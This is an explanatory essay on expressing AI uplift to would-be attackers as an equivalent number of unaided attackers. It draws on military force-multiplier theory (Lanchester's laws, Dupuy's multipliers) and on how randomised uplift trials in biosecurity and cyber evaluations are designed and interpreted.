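# Measuring AI assistance to attackers as an equivalent number of unaided attackers

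## What a force multiplier is, and what "uplift" from AI means

A force multiplier is anything that lets a force achieve what would otherwise take a larger force. The term comes from military analysis, where it can also refer to a number. If one person with an AI assistant does as well at a task as five comparable people without it, the assistant is a force multiplier of five. Governments, universities and AI companies already run experiments on how much AI systems help people with tasks related to biological, chemical and cyber attacks, and they report the help as a gain in performance. Converting that gain into an equivalent number of unaided attackers is harder than the example of five people makes it look, and may not be possible.

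### The military term

In the numerical sense, the multiplier is the factor by which a force would have to grow to be equally effective without the advantage. The usual example is that if a force with GPS achieves what a force five times as large achieves without it, GPS has a multiplier of five. The five is only an illustration, but people quote it often enough that it can be mistaken for a finding.

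The US military's dictionary of terms, *JP 1-02* (2005), described a force multiplier as a capability that "significantly increases the combat potential" of the force using it and so makes success more likely. This definition doesn't specify how large an increase is significant or what unit to measure combat potential in. Both a night-vision sight and a good sergeant qualify. The Department of Defense's *DOD Dictionary of Military and Associated Terms* (2021) no longer includes the term, though the old definition still circulates as the official one.

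Craig Koerner of the US Naval War College thinks, in *Constant Multiplication of "Force Multiplier"*, that loose use has ruined a good term. He recalls that it was once a literal number, by which the analyst Trevor Dupuy multiplied a score for an army's weapons, and complains that it now means little more than "useful thing". He takes longer-range munitions as an example. Firing from beyond the enemy's reach may decide a battle if the weapons usually kill their targets, and may matter little if they usually miss. Neither result resembles what would happen if every unit did more of what it did before, which is what multiplying a force ought to mean.

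That objection also applies to AI. An assistant that supplies one missing piece of knowledge may help far more than four extra people would if a task is stalled for lack of that knowledge, but it may not help at all if the task is stalled for lack of materials. A single number can still describe the assistant's effect on one task, but there is little reason to expect the same number on the next.

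Fox (1990), in *Application of Pseudo-Boolean Models in Weapon System Design*, had already called the term a buzzword "without quantitative substance" and tried to quantify it. His multiplier is the effectiveness of a new system divided by that of a baseline system. The battle tank that his computer model put together came out 30 to 50% more effective than an earlier tank, a multiplier of 1.3 to 1.5. This number is valid, but it compares the effectiveness of two tanks, while the GPS example concerns how many units it would take to be equally effective. The two figures agree in general only if effectiveness rises in proportion to numbers, so that twice as many old tanks are exactly twice as effective.

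### Counting attackers

For attackers, the headcount version works like this. Take *n* people who have the AI system and record the result they achieve. Then find *N*, the number of comparable people without the system who achieve the same result. Call the quotient the equivalent-attacker ratio:

M = N / n

To take two invented examples, M is 5 if one assisted person matches five unaided people, and 10/4, or 2.5, if four assisted people match ten unaided people. A value of 1 means the AI made no difference. A value below 1 means people did worse with it, as they might if it confidently gave them bad advice.

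M has no meaning until someone defines words like "comparable" and "the same result" by deciding whose skills, which task, and how much time and money to consider. M may also change with *n*. For example, an assistant that makes one person the equal of five does not necessarily make ten people the equal of fifty.

### What people mean by uplift

Researchers who test AI systems for misuse usually speak of uplift rather than force multipliers. In its plainest sense, uplift is how much access to an AI system changes what people can do. Someone who does well with an AI system but would have done just as well without it has had no uplift.

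Beyond that, leading organisations define uplift in contradictory ways, according to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a workshop paper that proposes standards for such experiments. Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, count any increase in human performance that comes from access to AI, whether a student writes a better essay or a criminal makes a better plan. The UK government's AI Security Institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, used the term only for studies of how bad actors might use AI to carry out harmful tasks in the real world. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, also has serious harm in mind, specifically from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but gave no definition that an experimenter could use to decide what to measure. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, seldom used the word, and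 when it did, it meant the improvement of one model version over another, which is not a measure of human performance.

OpenAI does track the human kind of uplift, but describes it differently. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) quotes its commitment to track whether models give "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices who want to create biological threats, where "counterfactual" means help beyond what the novices would have had anyway. Anthropic uses the phrase "significantly help". The Pentagon's 2005 definition of a force multiplier also used "significantly", and neither attaches a number to the word.

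Vaccaro and colleagues define harmful uplift as the increase in a user's ability to cause harm beyond what conventional tools already allow. They measure it with a ratio, U, which is the performance of people with AI divided by the performance of people without it. A U of 5 means that AI raised performance fivefold, and they give this as an example of the smallest effect that a safety study should be large enough to detect. If people without AI score zero, the ratio becomes infinite, and they treat that as a warning that the AI has made a new capability possible. U has the same structure as the ratio Fox used for tanks.

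*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), which reports a small pilot experiment, defines uplift more strictly. Under its definition, "real uplift" occurs only when an AI system enables an untrained person to competently perform a complex technical task. A novice who improves but still can't do the task competently has had uplift in RAND's sense but not in this one.

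None of these definitions gives a number of attackers. The threshold gives a yes or a no, and OpenAI's version-to-version gain doesn't count people. U is the easiest to confuse with M, because both are ratios that equal 1 when the AI changes nothing. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports an example from the UK institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which draws on the institute's research on more than 30 AI systems. AI models made it almost five times more likely that a non-expert could write a feasible laboratory protocol for one virus-related task, compared with using only the internet. This figure compares one novice's chance of success with another's. It doesn't show that one novice with AI is worth about five without, because it doesn't give the chance that five novices with only the internet would have had.

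### How a trial measures uplift

The standard way to measure the effect of access to AI is a randomised controlled trial. The experimenters randomly assign participants to a group with the AI system or a control group without it. Both groups attempt the same task, and the experimenters compare the results.

Random assignment is important because, if participants could choose their group, the more able or more eager might all pick the AI. The gap between the groups would then reflect their ability as well as the help they received. Random assignment spreads ability, eagerness and traits nobody thought to record evenly across both groups, apart from chance differences.

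*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* compared a control group that had the internet with a group that had the internet plus ChatGPT o1, on a complex procedure common in biological research. Letting the control group use a search engine is the right choice, because a real attacker without AI would still have one and, as Vaccaro and colleagues point out, taking it away would make unaided people look artificially weak. They also want a further condition in which the AI attempts the task alone. If the AI does as well alone as it does with a person, the person was only passing on its answers, and it is doubtful whether "one assisted attacker" is the right thing to count.

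Trials of this kind go wrong in ways that medical trials mostly do not. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* lists these problems, including control-group members who secretly use an AI model and companies that update the model mid-trial. Secret use tends to make AI look less helpful than it is, because part of the supposedly unaided group had help too. Any M calculated from such a trial will therefore tend to be too low.

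Luck also affects the result, and it evens out only when the groups are large. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 50 people try a task without AI and 5 succeed, while 50 others try it with AI and 10 succeed. The success rate has doubled, from 10% to 20%. A different hundred participants would have produced somewhat different counts, and a confidence interval expresses how much the result might vary. If the experiment were repeated many times, about 95 in 100 of the resulting 95% confidence intervals would contain the true value. For these counts, the 95% interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from about 0.7 to about 5.4, so the data are consistent with anything from an AI that slightly hinders people to one that multiplies their chances by five.

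Because that interval includes 1, the value for no effect, researchers would call the result "not statistically significant". The phrase means that the trial could not rule out luck, though readers often take it to mean that the AI did not help. The pilot in the biology laboratory had too little statistical power (the chance that a trial detects a real effect) from the start to produce a significant result. It was useful mainly for what the experimenters saw as people worked with the system.

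Researchers disagree about how strictly to guard against chance results. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* sets a significance level of 0.005 for new causal claims, which accepts a 1-in-200 risk of reporting an effect when there is none. Vaccaro and colleagues accept a 1-in-20 risk but ask for at least a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would matter, because they think overlooking a dangerous model does more harm than a false alarm. Their priority seems better for safety decisions. Estimating M, however, requires measuring the size of the effect as well as detecting it, so the width of the interval around the estimate matters more than either significance level.

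### Why anyone would want a headcount

One advantage of a count of people over the ratios that trials already produce is that the count doesn't change when a scoring scale is renumbered. Vaccaro and colleagues argue that U allows comparison across tasks and fields because it has no unit, whether the underlying measure is accuracy, speed or a subjective score. Their argument works for success rates but less well for scores. Suppose graders mark work from 0 to 10, and unaided people average 2 while assisted people average 6 (invented marks). U is 3. If the graders had numbered the same scale from 1 to 11, the averages for the same work would be 3 and 7, and U would fall to 2.3. M would not change, because it depends only on which unaided group matches the assisted one, and two groups with equal averages still have equal averages after everyone gains a point. An M of 5 would mean five people's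 worth of result in both biology and computer intrusion, although the people and the work would be very different.

The other advantage of a force multiplier is that it relates to the number of attackers, which is an obvious starting point for estimating how often attacks succeed. If ten people attempt something with AI at an M of 5 (another invented figure), and M holds for a group of that size, their results should match those of fifty unaided people. A doubled quality score can't be converted into a number of attackers this way.

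The obstacle is that *N* is missing from the evidence. Most uplift studies compare one person who has AI with one who doesn't. The laboratory pilot compared people with ChatGPT to people without it, and the UK institute's figure compares a non-expert who has AI with a non-expert who has only the internet. The design that Vaccaro and colleagues recommend allows for teams, but it compares a team with AI to a team without it and doesn't require the unaided team to be larger. To find M, somebody would also have to measure what groups of two, five and then twenty unaided people achieve, until a group matches the assisted person.

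Without those measurements, anyone who converts a trial into a headcount has to assume how results improve as people are added, and that assumption can determine the answer. In the invented trial, one person in ten succeeds without AI and one in five with it. If unaided people succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one of two succeeds is 19%, close to the assisted person's 20%, so M is about 2. If they all get stuck at the same step, so that when one fails the rest fail too, the chance stays at 10% however many people are added, and no number of them can match the assisted person.

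## How armies estimate the number of troops a piece of equipment is worth

To say how many extra troops a piece of equipment is worth, an analyst has to know what extra troops would have achieved. Frederick Lanchester, an English engineer, published the best-known theory of this in a 1916 book. It has two laws, each for a different way of fighting, and the same equipment is worth a different number of troops under each.

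### Lanchester's two laws

Suppose R red soldiers fight G green ones with aimed fire. Each red soldier puts r greens out of action per hour and each green soldier puts out g reds, so a side's losses depend only on how many enemies are shooting at it:

dR/dt = −gG  and  dG/dt = −rR

The left-hand sides are the rates at which the two forces change. MacKay (2005), in *Lanchester combat models*, divides one equation by the other to remove time, which leaves rR dR = gG dG. Integrating both sides shows that one quantity keeps the same value for the whole battle:

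rR² − gG² = constant

If this quantity is positive at the start, the number of reds can't reach zero, so they win. A force's fighting strength is therefore its effectiveness per soldier times the square of its numbers, a result known as the square law.

The linear law applies when soldiers fire blindly into an area that the enemy occupies. A bigger force then offers more targets, so losses depend on the number of people being shot at as well as the number shooting:

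dR/dt = −gGR  and  dG/dt = −rRG

Dividing as before gives r dR = g dG, so the constant is now rR − gG. Fighting strength is therefore effectiveness times numbers, rather than effectiveness times numbers squared. The same law holds for hand-to-hand combat in which each soldier can fight only one opponent at a time. *A Generalization of Lanchester's Model of Warfare* (2021) points out that a small increase in numbers easily makes up for a lack of skill under the square law but not under the linear one.

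Suppose the reds get equipment that multiplies r by e. Under the linear law, their strength becomes erR, the same as that of eR unequipped soldiers, so each equipped soldier is worth e unequipped ones. Under the square law, their strength becomes erR², which equals r(√e × R)², so each equipped soldier is worth only √e unequipped ones. If e is 4, then 100 equipped soldiers match 400 unequipped ones under the linear law and 200 under the square law.

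The gap arises because an extra soldier under aimed fire both shoots and gives the enemy one more person to hit, so the force loses a smaller share of its strength each hour. Equipment that only improves shooting lacks the second benefit. In the first minutes, the 100 equipped soldiers inflict losses at the rate of 400 unequipped ones, but the enemy wears down such a small force quickly, so over the whole battle they are worth 200. Under blind fire, a larger force takes more hits, which cancels the benefit of its size. *Mathematical models of intergroup conflicts* (2008) states that, under the square law, an army facing one twice its size has to be more than four times as effective to win, because at exactly four times the two wear each other away and neither wins.

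Some equipment also protects its users. If it cuts the rate at which each enemy soldier causes losses by a factor of d, the two effects multiply, and the equipment is worth ed times the troops under the linear law and √(ed) times under the square law. For example, equipment that quadruples the losses a soldier inflicts and halves the losses they suffer is worth 8 times the troops under the linear law and about 2.8 times under the square law.

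Tactics also affect how many troops a piece of equipment is worth. In one of MacKay's examples, the greens are three times as effective as the reds but half as numerous. Each green is worth √3 reds, about 1.7, so the greens lose. If they can fight the reds in two equal halves, one after the other, they win with nearly 60% of their force intact. By the same arithmetic, each green is then worth √6 reds, about 2.4, with no change in equipment. MacKay also suggests that a small, technologically superior force facing a crowd of targets may be fighting under something like the linear law even with aimed fire, because the crowd can't make full use of its numbers. Good equipment would then be worth closer to e than to √e.

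### How well the laws fit real battles

Analysts have used battle records to test whether fourfold firepower is worth two soldiers, as the square law implies, or four, as the linear law implies. *The Least Action-Augmented Lanchester Model* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reviews these attempts. For the American landing on Iwo Jima in 1945, the square law fits best. Its R², the share of the variation in the data that a model accounts for, is 0.99, compared with 0.94 for a logarithmic law and 0.90 for the linear law. An analyst who had tried only the linear law might well have been satisfied with the fit, and would have put the value of the equipment twice as high as the square law does. These fits were also made after the battle, with r and g chosen to match it, which is much easier than predicting a battle.

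The tank battle at Kursk in 1943 fits none of the basic laws. Researchers tried dividing it into phases and weighting the different kinds of forces, but neither helped, and the loss rates seemed to change during the battle. MacKay expects poor fits because the equations describe constant slaughter without tactics, and accurate records of such fighting are unlikely. The battles with good records tend to be series of small, separate engagements.

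One response is to estimate the exponent from data. If fighting strength is effectiveness times numbers to the power α, then equipment that multiplies effectiveness by e is worth e^(1/α) times the troops. The square law is the case α = 2 and the linear law is α = 1. MacKay cites an analysis of a range of battles that implies an α of 0.7, at which a soldier made four times as effective would be worth about seven soldiers. The exponent varied so much across other battles and other ways of counting the forces that he considers the general model "of little use in advance prediction of a particular battle's outcome".

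Analysts still use Lanchester's equations, including for the war in Ukraine, according to *The Wiener Path Integral Interpretation of the 3:1 Combat Rule* (2025). Because real combat data are hard to get, they often use simulated data instead, as *Modeling Competitive Dynamics with Heterogeneous Lanchester Equations* (2019) notes. For example, *Aggregate combat modeling using high-resolution simulation* (2026) estimates each side's loss rate from a detailed simulation, in which every detection, hit and kill depends partly on chance, and then compares Lanchester's predictions with the simulated casualties. Agreement between the two would mean that the equations summarise the simulation well, but not that either resembles a real battle.

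### Scores for weapons and units

Planning staffs have often compared forces by scoring their weapons. An analyst gives each type of weapon a score, multiplies it by the number of those weapons in a unit, adds up the results and adjusts the total for things like training. Dividing one side's total by the other's gives a force ratio. By this method, a tank's worth in riflemen is its score divided by a rifleman's score.

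Many of these scores rest on judgement. The US Army developed one scoring system, Weighted Equipment Indices/Weighted Unit Value, in the early 1970s. It spread through the Defense Department until officials abandoned it as too subjective. A spreadsheet that the Army's staff college introduced in 2012 uses newer scores, which apparently come from runs of a combat model. The Dupuy Institute, a research organisation that continues Trevor Dupuy's work, objects that nobody has validated such tools against history. The spreadsheet also estimates casualties from force ratios, although historical studies have found no correlation between the two.

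Adding up scores also has a mathematical problem. MacKay describes a practice of giving each tank a fighting power of 30, so that 1,000 troops and 20 tanks count as 1,600 units. That sum is right under the linear law. Under the square law, the strength of a mixed force is its average effectiveness times the square of the total number of troops and tanks, so this force equals about 1,280 ordinary troops. Each tank then adds the equivalent of about 14 troops rather than 30, if a tank is no harder to destroy than a soldier.

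Planners usually compare the resulting ratio with a rule of thumb that an attacker needs three times the defender's strength. The Army's analysts examined troop numbers using a database of 598 battles between 1600 and 1973, compiled by Dupuy's research group. Attackers with at least a 3-to-1 advantage won 74% of the time. Between a 1-to-1.5 disadvantage and just under a 3-to-1 advantage, their win rate varied only from 58 to 63%.

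Part of the explanation is that commanders choose their battles. Dupuy estimated that surprise multiplies a force's strength by 1.5 to 2.5, and that attackers who expect to achieve surprise, or who trust that their troops are better, will attack with fewer of them. The outnumbered attackers in the database were therefore often strong in other ways, so the data probably understate the advantage of having more troops. Random assignment would remove this bias, but armies don't choose their battles at random.

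### Dupuy's fitted multipliers

Dupuy also began with weapons, but he used the results of past battles to correct his estimates. He calculated each side's combat power from its weapons, adjusted it for terrain, posture and the difficulty of the mission, and compared the predicted outcomes with the real ones. According to Koerner, some nations' armies consistently did better than their weapons suggested and others did worse, so Dupuy multiplied each army's combat power by a fixed number to correct the error. For example, if a hypothetical army with a combat power of 100 regularly fought as well as the model predicted for an army with 120, its multiplier would be 1.2.

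The fitted multiplier covers everything the model leaves out, such as training, morale and the quality of headquarters, and can't separate their effects. If an army received new radios and better training in the same year, the multiplier would rise without showing which had helped.

Dupuy chose the multipliers to remove past errors, so they are bound to do well on the battles he fitted them to. Taylor (2018), in *Scoring Weapons And Aggregation In Trevor Dupuy’s Combat Models*, defends the approach as scientifically sound and thinks many critics mistook a lack of mathematical sophistication for a lack of validity. He may be right about the critics, but to settle whether the approach is sound, we would need the multipliers' success rate on battles Dupuy did not fit them to.

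### Comparing a force with and without the equipment

The most direct method applies the definition of a force multiplier literally. An analyst keeps the mission and the opponent fixed and enlarges a force without the equipment until it achieves what the equipped force did.

The Egyptian journalist Mohamed Heikal did something like this by accident after the 1967 war with Israel. He calculated how many missions the Israeli air force could fly, found that the number of strikes on Egypt was far higher, and concluded that American aircraft had flown the rest. But he had assumed that an Israeli aircraft spent about four hours on the ground between missions, and the real time was about 15 minutes. The American aircraft he imagined were the extra force Israel would have needed without its fast ground crews. If each mission took an hour in the air (an invented figure), the fast crews would cut the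 time per mission from five hours to an hour and a quarter, a multiplier of 4. Koerner accepts this as a proper use of the term because each aircraft did more of what it already did, though the arithmetic ignores losses.

*The Dollars and Sense of Command and Control* (Bjorklund, 1995) collects similar estimates for systems that carry information and orders. David Alberts calculated that more reliable messages to US nuclear forces would give a multiplier of 1.32 for submarine-launched missiles, 1.17 for bombers and 1.00 (no gain) for land-based missiles. If every submarine missile has the same chance of receiving its order, 100 of them with the new system cover as many targets as 132 without it, so this multiplier can be read as an equivalent number of missiles. Alberts also estimated that an automated system would cut the time needed to assign a weapon to a target from six minutes to three.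 Doubling the speed doesn't make the system worth a second planning staff, because two staffs may take as long as one to make a single decision.

Historical comparisons are less precise. At Midway in 1942, the United States had broken Japanese codes and used three aircraft carriers to defeat a fleet with four. Bjorklund suggests that command and control multiplied the American force by 4/3, or 1.33. But Japan lost all four carriers and the United States lost only one, so the American advantage was probably larger than the minimum needed to offset Japan's extra carrier. Bjorklund acknowledges that this advantage also had many causes. The estimate also depends on counting only carriers, because the Americans had more capital ships overall, 25 to Japan's 20.

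Simulation allows more control. Fox reports that an analyst named Galing replayed a training exercise on a computer in 1989, changed key decisions and asked a panel of Army experts to grade the results. Better command and control improved the results by 30 to 40%. But Galing didn't vary the size of the force, so his result is a ratio of grades, not a number of troops. He could just as easily have rerun the exercise with more troops instead of better decisions until the grades matched.

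### Where extra troops add little

All these methods depend on troop numbers affecting the outcome, but in irregular wars the effect is often small. Andrew Hossack and colleagues at the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) analysed 34 asymmetric conflicts since the First World War. According to the Dupuy Institute's account, they found only a weak relationship between force ratios and success. Governments with ten times as many troops as the insurgents had a 47% chance of success, and those with a hundred times as many had a 77% chance.

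A weak relationship of this kind produces very large multipliers, because sending more troops raises the chance of success so little. On the Dstl figures, equipment that raised the chance of success from 47% to 77% would be worth ten times the troops. If the chance rises by the same amount each time the force is multiplied by a given factor, a rise of ten percentage points would be worth slightly more than doubling the troops.

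Researchers disagree about how much troop numbers matter. The Dupuy Institute's study of 83 cases found that outcomes followed the force ratio closely. Against broadly popular insurgencies, governments lost every time their advantage was 5 to 1 or less, and won three-quarters of the time at 10 to 1 or more. Jeffrey Friedman, then at Harvard, used a larger set of about 170 insurgencies and found a much weaker effect. In his model, going from 5 to 80 troops per thousand inhabitants raised the probability of success by less than 15%. Equipment with the same modest effect would therefore count as multiplying the number of troops by 16. Analysts at the Institute for Defense Analyses refused to use ratios of troops to insurgents because they didn't trust any count of the insurgents.

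None of these were experiments, and governments may send the most troops to the wars that are going worst, which would hide some of the benefit. But Dupuy also found diminishing returns in conventional battles. The Dupuy Institute's *Human Factors In Warfare* describes how he compared predicted and actual results from the Second World War and the Arab-Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973. Forces with more than twice the enemy's combat power seldom did proportionally better than forces with exactly twice. Attackers sometimes gained a little from a larger advantage, but defenders gained nothing. Dupuy attributed this to the friction that builds up as more soldiers interact, and to units usually stopping fighting long before they are destroyed. If he was right, the square law is badly wrong for large advantages, and the value of new equipment depends on how strong the force already was.

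### Criticisms and replies

Koerner complains that "force multiplier" has come to mean "useful thing." He recalls a writer who called the addition of Japanese forces a force multiplier for the United States, although extra forces add to a force rather than multiply it. Fox found that the Army had called a tank's resilience a powerful force multiplier and signals specialists had said the same of a communications network, but he found no way in the literature to compare the two. Bjorklund wrote that the term had been applied to command systems for nearly three decades, yet nobody could say whether the multiplier was 2, 1.2, 3.7 or 0.73.

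Some equipment may really have a multiplier below 1, and RAND's *The force divisor* makes this point about high-technology weapons. Bjorklund's example is the Battle of the Somme in 1916, where General Haig used field telephones to control the British attack so closely that his commanders at the front couldn't react to events. The Germans later used a system that left decisions to front-line officers, and retook in four days the ground that the British had fought over for four months.

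Bjorklund replies to the sceptics that planners have to value such systems somehow, because when budgets shrink, the money goes to weapons unless someone can show what the radios contribute. He proposes measuring their worth by commanders' preferences, which may help to divide a budget but doesn't produce a number of troops. Dupuy, by contrast, concluded from his own finding of diminishing returns that commanders need more precise multipliers than Army doctrine gave them, because a commander who wants to avoid wasting troops has to know when he has reached a 2-to-1 advantage in combat power.

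The British Army has revived the argument. Its chief set out to double and then triple its lethality, and in 2025 a government defence review recommended a tenfold increase and finding a way to measure it. *Measuring Lethality* (Reynolds and Watling, 2026) defines lethality as the rate at which a force inflicts damage relative to the rate at which it takes casualties. Reynolds and Watling argue that this is easy to measure after a battle but hard to predict. Lethality also depends on the enemy. A British tank should easily beat a light Russian armoured vehicle but is very vulnerable to a Russian attack helicopter, so it has no single level of lethality. They consider Lanchester's theory sound but of "remarkably little utility in assessing any real-world military outcomes".

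They object most strongly to reducing lethality to a single number, because that hides what lethality depends on. An army might give a tank more armour and a better gun, then save money by leaving out the stronger engine that the extra weight requires. The tank would score as more lethal but be useless in the field. Reynolds and Watling still think armies should measure, but they want several measures, including how long a force can keep fighting and how much damage it does for the cost. An army that counts only what it owns can't tell what effect it will have on an enemy. MacKay defends Lanchester's equations on similar grounds. They predict individual battles poorly, but teachers of tactics still value them because they make people think carefully about the conditions of a fight.

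### What a usable estimate requires

Reynolds and Watling also describe a case that comes close to a proper headcount. In September 2025 one of them observed a Ukrainian operation against three hardened targets, each of which took six guided rockets to destroy. Only about 30% of the rockets would have got through Russian air defences. The Ukrainians sent 118 cheap drones to suppress the defences, and all 18 rockets hit. Reynolds and Watling estimate that destroying the targets without the drones would have taken 60 rockets. The drones therefore multiplied the rocket force by 60/18, or 3.3.

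This estimate depends on an observed outcome, the destruction of the three targets, and on a model of what more rockets would have achieved without the drones. It also depends on the opponent. The 30% would change if the air defences did, just as the value of AI to an attacker could change if the defender also used AI.

The choice of model can greatly change the answer. If each of 60 rockets has a 30% chance of getting through, 18 get through on average, enough for six hits on each of three targets. But if the rockets succeed or fail independently and 20 go to each target, the chance that every target takes at least six hits is only about 20%. Raising that chance to 90% requires 102 rockets, which increases the multiplier from 3.3 to 5.7. For attackers who use AI, the equivalent model would describe how groups of unaided people perform on technical tasks, and neither Lanchester's laws nor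 the battle records can provide it.

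## Choosing the attackers, the outcome and what is held equal

Reynolds and Watling could quantify the effect of the Ukrainian drones because they knew the unit to count (guided rockets), the result to match (three destroyed targets) and the obstacle (Russian air defences). Anyone who estimates an equivalent-attacker ratio for AI has to settle the same three things first. Two research teams that settle them differently can get very different ratios for the same AI system, even if both test it competently.

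### Whose performance to multiply

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) suggests that people with some university training in biology may gain more from AI than complete novices, because they ask more precise questions and can judge the answers. Experts from a neighbouring field can use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge. Experts in the field itself are more likely to gain speed and help with troubleshooting than new abilities.

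A trial could reasonably study any of these groups. Novices are by far the most numerous, so helping them could greatly increase the number of people capable of an attack. But nearly all of them may fail a hard task with or without AI, which leaves little to measure. People with basic training are more likely to succeed often enough for a trial to compare success rates. Experts are few but start closest to success. An organised team can pool skills and facilities, so it can act on information that a lone attacker could not use. But it may gain less from AI if one of its members already knows what the AI would tell them.

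The group with the largest ratio isn't necessarily the one whose gain matters most. Suppose AI raises novices' chance of success from 1% to 5% and a well-equipped team's from 60% to 75%. The ratio is 5 for the novices and only 1.25 for the team, but the team gained 15 percentage points and the novices gained 4. Chan and colleagues expect that states, similarly, may get less relative uplift because they are already capable, but could do more with it. They recommend reporting uplift separately for each kind of user. A single average would depend on how many people of each kind the experimenters recruited.

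Skill labels also vary. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities, defines a "novice" as anyone with a basic relevant technical background. A biology graduate could therefore count as a novice under OpenAI's definition but as trained in someone else's trial.

### What counts as success

An attack has many steps, and a trial usually tests only a few of them. Chan and colleagues want separate measurements of finding information, planning, troubleshooting, physical work and recovering from failure. Written plans are cheap and fairly safe to test, but a ratio measured for planning may not hold for the physical work. Testing the whole task would be more informative but is usually too dangerous.

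One solution is to test the steps that hold attackers back the most. Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, take this approach in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*. They looked for bottlenecks in records of past breaches and asked experts how many resources each phase of an attack had taken. They concentrated on bottlenecks because speeding up a short step barely shortens the whole attack. In an invented example, if an attack takes 100 hours and AI makes a 5-hour step ten times faster, the ratio for that step is 10, but the attack still takes 95.5 hours, so the ratio for the whole attack is 1.05.

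The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, advises companies to describe each cyber threat in detail, including the attacker, techniques, attack stages and likely damage. Experimenters could use such a description to define success.

Evaluators also have to decide whether to measure the chance of at least one success or the number of successes. The chance of at least one matters for biological attacks, because a single one could be a catastrophe. With ransomware, each successful attack adds to the damage, so the number matters more. The same trial can give a different ratio for each measure.

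### What to hold equal

The time limit alone can determine how much the AI appears to help. Suppose everyone with AI finishes a task in 20 hours and everyone without it finishes in 60. With a 40-hour limit, only the people with AI succeed, so the AI appears to have given them a new ability. With an 80-hour limit, everyone succeeds and the AI appears to make no difference to success. A short limit makes sense if real attackers would have to hurry, for example because the police are looking for them, and a long one makes sense if they could wait.

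Money and equipment cause a problem specific to headcounts. If each unaided person has a separate budget and workbench, five people have five times the money and equipment as well as five times the labour. The ratio then reflects all three, and shows how many separately equipped attackers the AI is worth. If the five share one budget and workbench, they may get in each other's way, and the ratio shows how many extra people the AI is worth to one group. Both arrangements are reasonable, but a study has to state which it used.

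Outside help matters because a group working without the AI may not need it if they can phone a specialist. Experimenters should allow the help that the attackers they have in mind could really get.

The companies also disagree about which tools unaided people have. OpenAI uses a baseline of unlimited access to the tools of 2021. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview uses the tools of 2023, which included weaker AI models. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses a baseline without generative AI. Help that a chatbot could already give in 2023 therefore counts as uplift for OpenAI and Google but not for Anthropic.

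Finally, the experimenters have to choose which version of the AI to use. Anthropic generally gave the people who tested Claude Mythos 5.1 on biology and chemistry an earlier version with its safeguards removed. That is the right choice for measuring what the model could do for an attacker who got past the safeguards. A study of what ordinary customers can get from the model would leave the safeguards on.

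### Four quantities that people call a multiplier

Two teams that agree on all this can still report different numbers, because "multiplier" can refer to at least four quantities. Suppose, with invented figures, that novices attempt a practice task, and AI raises their success rate from 10% to 40% and cuts the time per attempt from 40 hours to 20. Specialists without AI also succeed 40% of the time.

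The success ratio is 40% divided by 10%, or 4. If a hundred people attempt the task separately, AI raises the expected number of successes from 10 to 40, the same number that 400 unaided people would produce. The ratio's maximum depends on the baseline. If half of the unaided people had succeeded, the ratio could not exceed 2, however good the AI was.

The attempts ratio is about 4.8. Four independent unaided attempts have a 34% chance of at least one success and five have a 41% chance, so it takes slightly fewer than five to match one assisted attempt. This ratio equals the equivalent-attacker ratio only if the unaided people work separately, succeed or fail independently and need just one success. A real team might do better by sharing ideas.

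The labour ratio is 8. Unaided novices need an average of 10 attempts, or 400 hours, per success, while assisted novices need 2.5 attempts, or 50 hours. This ratio is higher than the other two because it also includes the time that AI saves on each attempt. It excludes the AI's running time, which a study of costs would have to include.

The fourth quantity is substitution for a kind of person the attackers don't have, where a novice with AI does as well as a specialist without it. A ratio of headcounts can't measure this, because novices and specialists are different units. Dividing one specialist by one novice gives 1, which as an equivalent-attacker ratio would mean that the AI made no difference. On a harder task, the specialist might outperform any number of unaided novices. How much the substitution matters depends on whether the attackers could have recruited a specialist anyway.

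| Quantity | Invented case | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Success ratio | 4 | If the same number of people try, how many times as many succeed? |
| Attempts ratio | about 4.8 | How many separate unaided attempts give the same chance of at least one success as one assisted attempt? |
| Labour ratio | 8 | How many times as much can attackers achieve per hour of their own work? |
| Substitution | novice with AI matches a specialist | Can attackers now do without someone they couldn't recruit? |

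Anthropic measures substitution by having experts rate a model's help from 0 to 4. A 1 means the help is comparable to a junior specialist's, a 3 means it is like consulting a knowledgeable specialist, and a 4 means it is comparable to a world-leading expert's. The scale only ranks kinds of help, so a 4 doesn't mean twice as much help as a 2. For Claude Mythos 5.1, two chemistry experts found the help comparable to a knowledgeable expert's and a third gave it a 0, so an average rating would not reflect what any of them found.

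Anthropic also ran an exercise on whether generalists with AI can match specialists. Five biologists with doctorates, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Two of the biologists specialized in plant disease, and the other three were general microbiologists. The specialist teams scored slightly higher, but the graders couldn't reliably tell the two kinds of team apart, and the best generalist team beat one specialist team on every measure. This suggests that a specialist added little once a team had the model, though five teams is a very small sample. Every team had the model, so the exercise doesn't show how much worse the generalists would have done without it. Seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model, but results from a group that tried it that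 way would be stronger evidence.

### Which quantity the companies' thresholds concern

Rodriguez and colleagues distinguish two kinds of uplift that people tend to merge when they use the word "multiplier". Capability uplift improves people's skills, so that more of them can launch sophisticated attacks. The success ratio and substitution are its natural measures. Throughput uplift makes attacks faster and more numerous, which the labour ratio captures better. An AI system could provide a lot of one and little of the other. For example, it might save skilled hackers half their time and still be useless to beginners.

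Anthropic encountered this difference when wording its thresholds. Its CB-1 threshold covers known types of weapon. A model reaches it if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to obtain and use chemical or biological weapons with the potential for catastrophic damage. A trial could assess this help with a success ratio.

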